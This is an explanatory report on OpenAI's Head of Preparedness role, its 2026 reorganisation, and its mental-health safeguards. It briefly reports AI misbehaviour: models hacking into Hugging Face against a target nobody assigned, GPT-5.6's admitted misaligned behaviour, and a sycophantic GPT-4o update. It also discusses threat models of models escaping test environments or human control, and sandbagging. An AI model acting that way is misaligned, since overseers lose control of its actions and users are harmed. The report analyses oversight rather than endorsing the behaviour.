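The job was a full-time position in OpenAI's Safety Systems department in San Francisco. OpenAI listed a single salary figure, $555,000, but called it an estimate that could vary with a candidate's skills and experience. The package also included equity and possibly a bonus. OpenAI did not state the equity's value, so outsiders could not calculate the total pay.

OpenAI has also advertised for a technical lead in safety research, at $460,000 to $555,000. The new head's salary was at the top of that range, so it was less exceptional at OpenAI than it looked from outside, though the equity may have differed much more.

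The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" doing the core research and would depend on other parts of the company for the rest. OpenAI called the head the "directly responsible leader" for building and coordinating tests, threat models and safeguards, which would make the head responsible for a good deal of work by people who reported to someone else.

OpenAI listed six duties, the broadest of which was to own the preparedness strategy "end-to-end". This mostly means making sure the parts fit together. For instance, if testers found that a model could carry out a long cyberattack, the head would need to check that someone was building monitoring for long attacks as well as refusals for single questions.

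The second duty was to develop capability evaluations that are "precise, robust, and scalable across rapid product cycles". In its framework, OpenAI aims for tests with high precision and high recall, meaning that most of the models they flag are dangerous and that they miss few dangerous models. The tests also have to run quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and its successor on 18 December, the day the listing appeared. A month leaves little time for slow work like laboratory studies, so the head would have to decide which models needed it.

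Third, the head would oversee the design of safeguards "across major risk areas (e.g., cyber, bio)" and make sure they matched the threat models, because a safeguard can work well and still address the wrong danger.

The fourth duty was to guide the interpretation of test results and ensure that they "directly inform launch decisions, policy choices, and safety cases". OpenAI had faced a problem of interpretation weeks earlier, when its own hacking tests and Irregular's gave conflicting results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

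The head would also revise the framework as "new risks, capabilities, or external expectations emerge". This work would probably come soon, because OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and had last updated it on 15 April 2025. The head could propose changes, but the Safety Advisory Group would review them and leadership would decide.

The last duty was to work with the research, engineering, product, enforcement and governance teams, and with outside partners, to make preparedness part of how OpenAI released its products. With a small team and many responsibilities, the head would probably spend much of the week on this coordination.

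OpenAI wanted candidates with deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. They should have designed or run rigorous evaluations of complex systems, led technical teams or projects that crossed departments, and be comfortable making "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty". Experience with threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive models was welcome but optional. OpenAI did not specify a degree or a number of years of experience.

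### What Altman wrote

*OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes much of Altman's post. He opened by announcing the vacancy and calling the role critical, then wrote that models could now do "many great things" but were "also starting to present some real challenges".

People sometimes misquote Altman's "starting to present" as "beginning to present". He used "beginning to" in his next sentence, about models so good at computer security that "they are beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". MobileSyrup left "starting to" out of its summary, which made the challenges sound more established than Altman had. But it reproduced his words below the summary.

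After naming mental health and computer security, Altman said OpenAI had "a strong foundation of measuring growing capabilities", but Rogelberg quotes him as adding that it now needed a "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse those capabilities. He said it also had to learn how to limit the harm "both in our products and in the world" without losing the benefits.

A capability evaluation cannot provide all of this information. A high score on a set of hacking challenges does not show how many customers are criminals, or how much damage one of them could do before OpenAI closed the account.

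Altman warned that these questions were hard and had little precedent, and that many ideas that sound good have "edge cases", unusual situations in which they work badly. For example, restricting the strongest hacking tools to vetted security firms could shut out a volunteer who alone maintains a widely used free program.

Altman then invited applications from people who wanted to help with cybersecurity, biology and self-improving systems. In cybersecurity, he hoped to give defenders an advantage over attackers, "ideally by making all systems more secure". He finished by warning that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

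### Mental health in the post, the advertisement and the framework

Altman listed mental health first among the challenges but left it out of his invitation to apply. The advertised duties don't include it either.

| Subject | Altman's post | Advertised duties | Version 2 of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' mental health | First challenge, but not in the invitation | Absent | Outside the framework |
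| Cybersecurity | Second challenge, and in the invitation | Given as an example | Tracked Category |
| Biology | In the invitation | Given as an example | Tracked Category |
| AI self-improvement | In the invitation | Absent | Tracked Category |

The full advertisement mentions mental health only once, in the list of staff benefits, and OpenAI did not ask for experience in medicine or psychology. Some coverage gave a different impression. Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026), published on 2 January, introduced the job against a background of teenage suicides and "AI psychosis", so its readers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was hiring someone to deal with these problems.

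Altman may have mentioned mental health as an example of a harm that OpenAI's tests had missed. The sycophantic update of April 2025 had passed the company's checks, and he went on to argue for better measurement. This reading would explain why he called the events of 2025 a "preview" and then asked for help with other problems.

It is less clear whether the framework should have covered mental health. The document contains no separate assessment of mental-health harm against the five criteria for a Tracked Category.

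Such harm meets the plausibility criterion because OpenAI can identify a causal chain in which a model reinforces a delusion or a suicidal plan and the person acts on it. Hundreds of millions of other people use the same model, so the failure can happen many times. The criterion doesn't require proof that this has already happened.

It is harder to judge whether the harm was severe. The New York Times had found three deaths, far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the definition does not require the harm to happen all at once. OpenAI estimated in October that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT's answers led to the deaths of one in 500 of them, the total would be 2,400.

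That proportion is invented, and nobody knows the real one. It could be close to zero, and ChatGPT may have saved some people by directing them to a crisis line. Mental-health harm could therefore count as severe only if OpenAI added up very many separate cases.

Mental-health harm arguably meets the "net new" criterion, which also takes account of scale and cost. Suicide and delusions are older than chatbots, and a website or a manipulative friend can make either more likely, but no earlier tool could hold long private conversations with millions of people at once for almost nothing. The companion app Replika is only a partial exception because it ran on OpenAI's own technology.

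A suicide easily meets the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Growing dependence on a chatbot meets it less well, because the dependence develops over weeks, which leaves time to intervene. OpenAI can also change a faulty model, as it did in April, but this would only protect other users, not undo the harm to people already affected.

Mental health meets the measurability criterion least well. Capability tests are useful for hacking because a model generally becomes more dangerous as it gets better at breaking into systems, but a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable person depends much more on how it tends to behave. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, yet outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising people in distress. OpenAI tested that behaviour by grading ChatGPT's answers, without measuring what happened to the people who read them.

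The framework's safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models would also need rethinking. Someone in a mental-health crisis isn't malicious, and banning that person's account might make things worse. A sycophantic model is arguably misaligned, since OpenAI didn't intend it to behave that way. But most safeguards against misalignment, such as limiting a model's access to passwords and the internet, wouldn't change what it tells a distressed person.

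OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not making mental health a Tracked Category, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the second tier, the Research Categories. That tier includes capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", which describes mental health well. Two of its entries, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, already cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

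A Research Category would have committed OpenAI to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The new head could have proposed such a category when revising the framework.

### Whether the head could stop a release

Shibu (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* that the new head would have to "delay, restrict or redesign products" that might cause serious harm. This overstates the job's authority. The head's job in the advertisement is to ensure that test results "inform" launch decisions. Under the framework, the head has no vote and leadership makes "all final decisions".

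Suppose the Head of Preparedness becomes convinced, two days before a launch, that a model is much better at hacking than the automated tests indicate. The head can put these doubts in the Capabilities Report and urge the Safety Advisory Group to order a deep dive. Altman can still release the model even if the group recommends delaying the launch.

The head could then try the board's Safety and Security Committee, but version 2 of the framework dropped the team's monthly report to the board and gives the head no other right to report to the board directly. The head could still raise a concern about a violation of the framework through the same company policy as any other employee.

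The head would have some leverage because the framework requires automated tests. Leadership could overrule the head's interpretation of the results, but skipping the tests would break OpenAI's policy.

Shibu was closest to the truth about redesign, since the head would oversee the design of safeguards, which can change a product a great deal. SiliconANGLE was also partly right that the head would set risk thresholds. The High and Critical thresholds are part of the framework, so changing them would require leadership's approval. But a head who ran the automated tests could have a large say in each test's "indicative threshold", and a low threshold would send more models for closer examination.

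Altman could have given the job more power without rewriting anything, by making the head chair of the Safety Advisory Group or by delegating release decisions to that person. OpenAI promised neither in the advertisement. The job was also "at-will", as most American jobs are. OpenAI could therefore generally dismiss the head without giving a reason, which is uncomfortable for someone who may have to bring the chief executive unwelcome results.

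### Reactions

Quartz suggested that the vacancy might be a sign that the industry was maturing, or that it was hiring someone to stand "closer to the blast radius". It also described the work as more "industrial plumbing" than moral philosophy. That is a good description of the advertised duties, most of which concern getting tests, safeguards and release decisions to work together.

The practical case for hiring someone was strong. The job had been vacant for about nine months, and OpenAI expected its models to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity soon. Criminals were already using AI in serious attacks. Athrappully pointed to an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described a hacker who had used its Claude model to get into the networks of 17 organisations, analyse stolen data and write ransom notes tailored to the victims. One person responsible for the whole would also be more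 likely to notice gaps between teams, which could exist even if each team did its own part well.

Rogelberg connected the vacancy with a wider concern among businesses about AI risk. AlphaSense, a financial data company, found that 418 companies worth at least $1 billion mentioned AI-related harm to their reputation in regulatory filings during the first 11 months of 2025. Reports of such harm were up 46% on 2024. The filings are only loosely relevant to this job, because the companies were worried about problems such as biased data and security leaks, which fall well below the framework's definition of severe harm.

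The sharpest criticism came from Gizmodo's *‘This Will Be a Stressful Job’*, which called the position "horrifying". It objected to the suggestion that OpenAI's models already behaved as intended, and listed the year's failures, including invented material in legal filings and fake bikini pictures ChatGPT had made from photographs of clothed women. It also criticised Altman's emphasis on how people could abuse the models. OpenAI had made a similar argument in court, citing rule violations as a possible cause of Adam Raine's death.

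This criticism of the word "abuse" seems fair. The word fits a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, but not a person who confides in ChatGPT and becomes more unwell. If OpenAI thought of harm mainly as abuse, it could miss harm from ordinary use, as its safety tests did in April 2025.

Gizmodo also speculated that revising the framework would partly mean showing that OpenAI had reduced risks enough to escape legal liability. Revising it would in any case change what a regulator could hold the company to once California's SB 53 applied in January 2026.

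Several critics were concerned about commercial pressure. Shibu cited the framework's clause on rivals that release dangerous models, though she didn't mention its conditions. Gizmodo noted that Altman had recently implied that OpenAI's annual revenue would grow from about $13 billion to $100 billion in less than two years. A Head of Preparedness who wanted a delay would have to ask a company with that goal to give up sales. OpenAI was open about the pace in its advertisement, which sought someone who could deliver "high-quality work on tight timelines".

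Capacity described the position as new, although OpenAI had appointed its first head of Preparedness in 2023. The first head had moved to other work after less than a year, and the second had also left the post for another job at the company. A candidate could reasonably have asked why both left. Their departures were one of the better reasons for doubt, and Capacity's mistake obscured them.

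## February to August 2026: a new head, then a dispute over whether the team exists

### The appointment

OpenAI filled the job less than seven weeks after advertising it. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro as the new Head of Preparedness on X. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026) reports that Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic.

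Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" for the job and wrote that he would "sleep better tonight". He expected OpenAI to be working with "extremely powerful models soon" and planned to make changes across the company with Scandinaro's help. According to The Decoder, Scandinaro acknowledged AI's large potential benefits in his own post, but warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and thought there was little time to prepare. Both men used stronger language than Altman had in December, when he wrote of "real challenges".

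The choice of an Anthropic employee had some significance because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. The hire may also have helped OpenAI commercially. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Tang that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. Scandinaro's arrival did not give the job any more formal power than OpenAI had advertised.

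He had little time to settle in. At about the same time, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity.

### What the team was recruiting for

Two of the Preparedness team's job advertisements show what kind of work it wanted done. Neither is dated, so OpenAI may have posted them before or after Scandinaro's time as head.

The threat modeler would be paid $325,000 and be responsible for OpenAI's "holistic approach" to identifying and forecasting severe risks. They would describe how people might misuse models for biological weapons, cyberattacks and "attack planning", which is not a Tracked Category, and how a model might escape human control. They would also check that the company's tests covered these dangers, and work with its "Bio and Cyber Leads" to estimate how much risk remained after safeguards. OpenAI described the person as a "central node" connecting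 technical, governance and policy staff. OpenAI had given much of this coordination to the head in its December advertisement.

The other job, for a researcher on the safety of recursive self-improvement, paid $380,000 to $500,000 and could be done in San Francisco or London. Besides the monitoring and audit work described earlier, OpenAI wanted prototypes of tools to check compliance with possible future AI safety agreements. For instance, if several companies or governments agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want to make sure the others were complying.

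The researcher was also expected to turn technical work into "established institutional practices" and to "secure buy-in" from other staff when necessary. This fits the team's position under the framework, which gave it no formal vote, so it had to persuade people.

OpenAI reports its preparedness tests mainly in system cards, which it issues in the company's name, so outsiders can't tell how much Scandinaro contributed to those that appeared between February and July.

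### The July reorganisation

On 10 July, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. Heidecke had led Safety Systems, the department that included Preparedness, since 2024. A critical newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, gave the end of July as his departure date.

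OpenAI had just combined its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. She was already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, expanded her title to vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams now reported to her. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

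Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Scandinaro was still Head of Preparedness at this point. His job sat in Safety Systems, so he presumably reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese. According to the newsletter, Glaese reported to Chen. An unwelcome test result sent up this line would have passed through two people responsible for both research and safety before it reached Altman. Scandinaro could perhaps have gone to Altman directly, since Altman had said the two would work very closely together.

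Explaining the change, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

That same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its most capable model so far at multi-step programming tasks, and admitted that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

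Others with safety backgrounds left besides Heidecke. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, announced that week that he was leaving after nine years. He had led the mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had closed the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Chloé Bakalar, who led the company's work on ethics, also left that summer.

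Other executives also left OpenAI, which makes these departures look less like a reaction to safety policy alone. The Next Web cited a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had left by mid-August 2026. The turnover included the heads of revenue and applications, at least one of whom stepped down because of illness.

### The dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and other outlets repeated the main claims. The work had continued, with senior staff in existing teams taking over different parts, such as biology and cybersecurity. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

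According to these accounts, OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of its stock-market listing. Altman had been asking staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Engadget at first described the change as "staff cuts", but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relayed a different explanation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. But one of the newspaper's sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

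An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adding that, as it understood, the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer Head of Preparedness. The Next Web left its article up beneath OpenAI's denial, admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

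| Question | The Financial Times, as others relayed it | OpenAI's reply and Engadget |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes |
| Who is responsible for the different risks? | Senior staff, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject |
| Where do these people sit? | Inside existing teams | Under Jain; OpenAI did not specify their teams |
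| Is Scandinaro still the head? | No, he has moved to work on self-improving AI | No, according to Engadget |

The two sides therefore agree that different people are responsible for different risks, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro stopped leading the team. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team.

The Next Web was only partly right to call the new arrangement "not in dispute". Its original article had placed decisions about dangerous models with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". If the subject leads all report to the head of safety, as OpenAI said, then they do not report to the people responsible for shipping products. But Jain reported to Glaese, whose job covered both research and safety, so the leads were not independent of model development either.

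Part of the disagreement may come from the word "team". The specialists share a manager, so OpenAI can reasonably call them one. But Jain was responsible for all of Safety Systems, so reporting to Jain doesn't distinguish a Preparedness team from the rest of the department. A distinct team would normally have its own members, some common work, and a leader responsible for all of it. OpenAI's reply established only that the subject leads existed and reported to Jain.

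The job advertisements slightly favour OpenAI. A copy of the self-improvement researcher's advertisement, indexed in mid-October, still described Preparedness as a team that was hiring, but this is weak evidence because companies often leave old wording in advertisements. The threat modeler's advertisement is more useful. OpenAI described a Preparedness team in it alongside separate leads for biology and cybersecurity, so dividing the work by subject doesn't prove that the team had gone.

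OpenAI most likely kept the team's name and specialists but removed the manager responsible for all of its work. "Disbanded" is too strong a word for that, but Engadget's "only change" makes it sound too small, because in December OpenAI had advertised for a "directly responsible leader" to fit tests, threat models and safeguards together. By August the person closest to that description was Jain, who also ran the rest of Safety Systems.

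### What became of Scandinaro and the title

Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. He moved to working on the implications of "recursive self-improving" AI, according to O'Brien's Verge article *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, which was based on the Financial Times report. The Next Web called this job narrower than his old one and probably harder.

The subject was also close to the centre of OpenAI's plans. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw "strong progress" towards its goal of an automated AI researcher. Some people think such systems could produce a breakthrough in AI safety, but the systems could also make models more capable faster than anyone can check them. OpenAI therefore had good reason to put an experienced safety specialist on the problem.

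Scandinaro may be the unnamed research leader for AI self-improvement whom OpenAI mentioned in its August reply. If so, he went from leading work on all three Tracked Categories to leading work on only one, still within Preparedness. OpenAI's advertisement for the self-improvement researcher supports this reading because it assigns that work to the Preparedness team, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it.

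Scandinaro had been head for almost six months, if he started when Altman announced his appointment and left when the Financial Times said the team closed. Aleksander Madry had lasted almost nine months and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela about eight, so each head served for less time than the one before. Like them, Scandinaro moved to other work inside OpenAI.

No successor was publicly known in early December 2026, though OpenAI could have appointed one without announcing it, as Candela's departure had gone unannounced for three weeks. Jain's position was also a little uncertain. In July she was interim head of Safety Systems, but in August OpenAI called her its head of safety, without "interim". OpenAI may have stopped looking for someone else, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

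### Should safety staff form a separate team?

Chen and Brockman defended the reorganisation by arguing that safety staff who work alongside a model's developers can act earlier. If a biologist on a training team notices that a new model has become much better at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments, the developers can still change its training data or start building a safeguard months before launch. A separate team that receives the finished model has fewer options, all likely to delay the release.

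People who work with a model every day also learn how to get the most out of it. That probably explains why OpenAI's own testers found a large improvement in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's hacking and the outside company Irregular found none. But a separate team inside OpenAI could have got to know the model just as well, so the example is a stronger argument for close access to models than for any particular reporting line.

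The Next Web criticised the change but also gave another argument for it. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed there while the people building the models carry on as before. Many organisations have moved their computer-security staff into engineering teams for this reason.

OpenAI's history gives this argument some support, because having separate teams did not give safety staff much influence. In August 2024, when Preparedness and AGI Readiness were both separate teams, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". The Superalignment team had lasted less than a year.

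Supporters of integration can also point out that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in early August 2026, after the reported break-up, because of the model's hacking ability. The company could evidently still restrain itself under the new arrangement. But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision, and much of the work behind it may have begun while Scandinaro was head.

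One argument for a separate team is that some risks span more than one subject. For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model can sometimes escape a test environment but can't do much damage to well-defended companies. The self-improvement lead might find that the same model can work unsupervised for days but is a mediocre researcher. Each could reasonably place the model below the High threshold, but someone who saw both results would recognize that it could escape and then work unsupervised for days.

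The Hugging Face break-in was this kind of problem, since the models used hacking skills and attacked a target nobody had given them. Under OpenAI's August arrangement, the leads could still compare findings, and Jain could require them to. The worry is that nobody below her would have this as a main duty, although a threat modeler could do some of this work.

The other concern is independence. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to weigh a delay against her own research goals. The newsletter article on Glaese's appointment objected to this structure more than to the number of safety leaders who had left. It highlighted Chen's sentence about faster training and shorter release cycles. Chen gave that as a reason to bring the two groups together, but it is also a reason to want some people whose success doesn't depend on meeting the schedule.

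The best evidence for this concern comes from the sycophantic update of April 2025. Working close to the model helped the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone notice the fault, but did not give them the power to stop the launch.

A separate Preparedness team would not have had that power either. The framework left OpenAI's leadership to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so The Next Web overstated the team's role when it wrote that a named team "owned" that decision under the old structure. The team could object, and outsiders knew whom to ask about the decision afterwards.

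It still helps for a team to be easy to identify. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment teams, reporters found out and the company had to explain itself. If a manager gradually moves a few specialists from safety tests to product work, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

Two disputes in October raised doubts that apply to either structure. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's summary, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes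 him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error"; he wanted it to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, a separate team would keep sending warnings to people too rushed to act on them, and embedded staff would be pressured to rush too. The pressure on embedded staff may be the worse problem, because they depend more on the goodwill of the colleagues they might have to slow down.

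Later that month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers warned that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The facts behind the dismissals remain disputed, but people who fear for their jobs are less likely to object to a launch, whoever their manager is.

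On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their staff work on site in a secure environment but are not employed by OpenAI. The rules cover conflicts of interest, how disputes are settled and how findings are published. The assessors can study the models closely without reporting to Glaese or Chen, though how much they find will depend on what OpenAI lets them examine.

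## 2026: what was done about mental-health harms

In 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, began estimating users' ages, and built ways for ChatGPT to detect a crisis that develops over several conversations. It published test results for some of these changes, but, as in 2025, the results covered only ChatGPT's answers, not users' health. By December, 33 lawsuits against the company had been coordinated in California, and nine states had brought their own.

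### Who at OpenAI did this work

Safety Systems, the department that included the Preparedness team, seems to have led the work on mental health. Its head, Johannes Heidecke, spoke to Platformer about the October 2025 changes to GPT-5 and described early work to make it easier for someone in crisis to message an emergency contact. When he left in July 2026, Saachi Jain took over the department and presumably this work. In its 2026 announcements, OpenAI credited outside advisers, including a network of more than 260 doctors in 60 countries, but didn't name the teams responsible.

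The Preparedness team probably never took charge of the work on mental-health harms. OpenAI mentions neither the team nor its framework when announcing age estimation, the new crisis features or the teenage version of ChatGPT. The team's advertisement for a threat modeler also lists kinds of misuse that are not closely related to a user's declining mental health. Individual members may still have helped, since they worked in the same department.

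Because mental-health harms fell outside the framework, a bad result on emotional reliance, for example, would not have triggered its rules on safeguards. OpenAI could still have blocked the launch under a separate promise, made in 2025, to do so for serious faults in a model's behaviour.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Updates to the model in spring 2025 had made it sycophantic. OpenAI had removed it in August 2025 but restored it after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model.

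OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o the second time because few people used it. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, so that could still be about 900,000 people, or fewer if the company was counting only each day's users.

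Retiring the model ended its users' exposure to its people-pleasing style, but some of them also lost a model they had grown attached to, as The Decoder noted. To learn which mattered more to their health, OpenAI would have to compare how the same people were doing before and after February, because a usage figure can't show this.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models, after it was retired from ChatGPT. A companion app could therefore keep using GPT-4o without the crisis features OpenAI was adding to ChatGPT.

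### Age estimation and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced on 20 January that it was starting to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the person is active, and how they use ChatGPT over time. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces their exposure to sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI also applies these protections when it is unsure of a user's age. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can prove their age with a selfie.

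The announcement gave no error rate. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan relays a later Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so the error could affect some 12 million of them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage mode who thought having to prove their age invaded their privacy.

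If OpenAI treats every doubtful account as a teenager's, it will mistake fewer minors for adults, but more adults will have to send a selfie. Only better information about users would reduce both problems. In October OpenAI said it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals.

The missed teenagers mattered especially because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. Its well-being council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". Keegan reports that people inside OpenAI also worried about users becoming emotionally dependent. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the mode was still coming. The council's advice may have influenced the decision, but the age errors alone would have been a good reason to wait.

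On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It reminds them to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts already received alerts in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI was adding alerts about eating disorders.

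OpenAI also began reporting in its system cards how well its models follow its standards for users under 18. It tests this with difficult conversations about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence.

A month before the launch, OpenAI defended teenagers' access to ChatGPT in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). It reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT used it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. We can infer little about emotional use from this figure, because the same teenager can revise for an exam and confide in ChatGPT in the same week.

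Common Sense Media, the children's technology nonprofit, at first supported the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that the protections worked (Torney and Radesky, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). On 8 October, after its own extensive tests found failures in five key areas, it called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Like OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, these tests don't show how often teenagers would meet such failures in ordinary use.

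### Changes to crisis responses

On 7 May, OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact, which turned Heidecke's idea of an emergency contact into a product. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour. If the staff agree that the case is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message suggesting that they check in with the user. The message gives only the general reason, not what the user wrote.

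Users can easily ignore crisis lines, as Platformer pointed out, and the feature addresses this because a friend who calls is harder to ignore. But it only helps people who set it up in advance and have someone suitable to name, so it will probably miss many of the most isolated users. OpenAI's announcement included no results on how often reviewers were right or whether the messages helped.

A week later OpenAI announced an attempt to fix the problem of long conversations, which outside psychiatrists had still found in GPT-5 the previous October. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. If someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday starts a new chat with a question about a medicine that seems harmless on its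 own, ChatGPT can use Monday's note to answer more carefully. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

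OpenAI did not publish the scores before or after the changes, so readers can't tell from these gains how often ChatGPT still fails. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving four failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten.

The company also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because ChatGPT may carry a mistake in a note into a later conversation, where the user has no obvious reason to expect it. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, so the system does not seem to make everyday use worse.

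The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional reliance. Someone whom ChatGPT was gradually drawing into a false belief would not benefit unless they also showed signs of danger to themselves or someone else. OpenAI suggested that it might later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, which would be the clearest link between its mental-health work and the risks that Preparedness handled.

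### The October post on community safety

OpenAI titled its post of 30 October "Community safety report and new protections for teens", but the post only promised the report. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with another every six months. The post was mainly about violence, as Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT teen safety*. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the new measures within a few weeks:

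- ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out.
- It will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent.
- It will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening.

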